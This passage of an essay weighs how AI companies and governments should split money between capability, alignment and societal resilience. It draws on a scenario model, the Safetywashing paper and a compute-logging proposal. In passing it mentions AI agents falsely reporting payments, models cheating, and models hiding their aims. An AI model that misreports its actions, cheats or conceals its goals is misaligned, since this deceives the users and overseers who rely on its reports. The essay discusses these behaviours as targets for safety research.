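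Gan also finds that a company should do much of its extra safety work early, because what it learns protects every later model. In the main scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety in this way reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Customers receive 11.5% less service than they otherwise would while the frontier advances. These figures follow from the scenario's assumptions and are not forecasts. The results depend most on how much risk a month of safety research removes, which Gan notes nobody has measured.

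### Safety work that also sells products

A rule that reserves a third of the budget for safety requires a way to identify safety work, which is difficult because the same research can improve both safety and capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, came partly from alignment research and also made chatbots useful enough to sell. A method that stops an agent from reporting payments it never made would protect the shopkeeper, but it would also lead more shopkeepers to buy the agent.

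*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined many models' results on ordinary ability tests into a single capability score, then checked how closely the models' results on safety tests followed it. Several popular safety tests followed it closely, including one that measures whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could therefore make a model more capable and present the better result as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. Other dangers got worse as capability rose. For example, more capable models knew more that could help someone make a weapon.

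The paper recommends concentrating safety research on problems that greater capability will not solve. This fits the allocation rule, since safety spending does little good where capability spending would have produced the same improvement anyway. But a correlation between capability and safety across models can mislead. The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, in which case that training explains some of the improvement. And a harm that will disappear in later models still hurts people who use current ones.

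By this standard, cheating is a good target for a safety budget, because more capable models do not seem to cheat less. Miscoordination between agents is a weaker target, since greater capability may reduce it anyway.

Recent proposals try to separate the budgets by recording what each computer does. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies log the user, model and computing hours for every job, then divide the jobs into capability research and everything else. In their illustration, capability research falls from 66% of computing power to 20%. They argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic method, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, the error would be small enough to enforce a cap on capability research but too large to verify a safety budget the size of Anthropic's.

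A cap on capability research avoids some of the problem, because a company gains nothing by relabelling customer service as safety, though it still has an incentive to relabel capability research. Companies already have reasons to pay for safety work that improves their products, so money from governments and charities will usually add more if it funds work that companies can't sell, such as testing a rival's model or finding out whether a model hides its aims. A company may still use the added safety to justify going faster, so the money reduces risk most reliably where something else limits the company's speed.

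### The model or society

The allocation rule also applies within a safety budget, which can be spent on making models better aligned or on helping society cope with existing models. Großmann argues that technical alignment should complement political and institutional measures rather than replace them, but does not say how much funding each should get.

The case for spending on the model is strongest where one repair reaches every copy, because the alternative, teaching a million shopkeepers to check their agents' work, would be slow and expensive. Alignment is also the better investment against an unrecoverable disaster, because resilience can't reduce a sudden, total loss.

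Spending on society's resilience also protects people from models that their developers aligned badly or not at all. Repairs to a hospital's software, for example, still help protect it after criminals remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Resilience also helps with harms that remain even if every model is aligned, such as courts receiving more honest claims than they can hear. Some of this spending is useful even without an AI disaster, since a hospital that can work without its computers is also ready for a power cut.

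Spending on alignment can provide only limited certainty about safety. Großmann cites proofs that no general procedure can confirm that every sufficiently complex AI system will behave safely in every situation. The proofs concern the worst case, and a restricted system, such as an agent that can pay only three approved suppliers, may be much easier to check. The proofs are a reason to keep some money for the failures that testing misses, but they don't show that alignment research is a poor investment.

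As an invented example, suppose AI will cause £100 billion of harm, of which better alignment could prevent £70 billion and resilience the other £30 billion. Each £1 billion spent on either one prevents 10% of the harm it could still prevent. The first billion for alignment prevents £7 billion of harm, and the first for resilience prevents £3 billion, so alignment should be funded first. After alignment has received about £8 billion, another billion spent on either would prevent about £3 billion, and from then on the money should be divided equally. The next pound should therefore not always go to the problem that was larger at the start.

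Judging by conference papers, researchers seem to have concentrated on the model so far. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counted 2,328 safety papers, of which 657 were about understanding what happens inside models and 457 about training them to be aligned. Only 45 were about the safety of groups of agents and 26 about policy and governance. Counting conference papers exaggerates the gap, because lawyers and economists publish elsewhere and hospitals don't publish papers when they repair their software. But the invented company that paid only a tenth of the loss cut its resilience spending far more than its safety spending, and real companies have the same incentive. Governments therefore have good reason to spend a larger share of their money on resilience than AI companies do, while still funding alignment research that no company would pay for.
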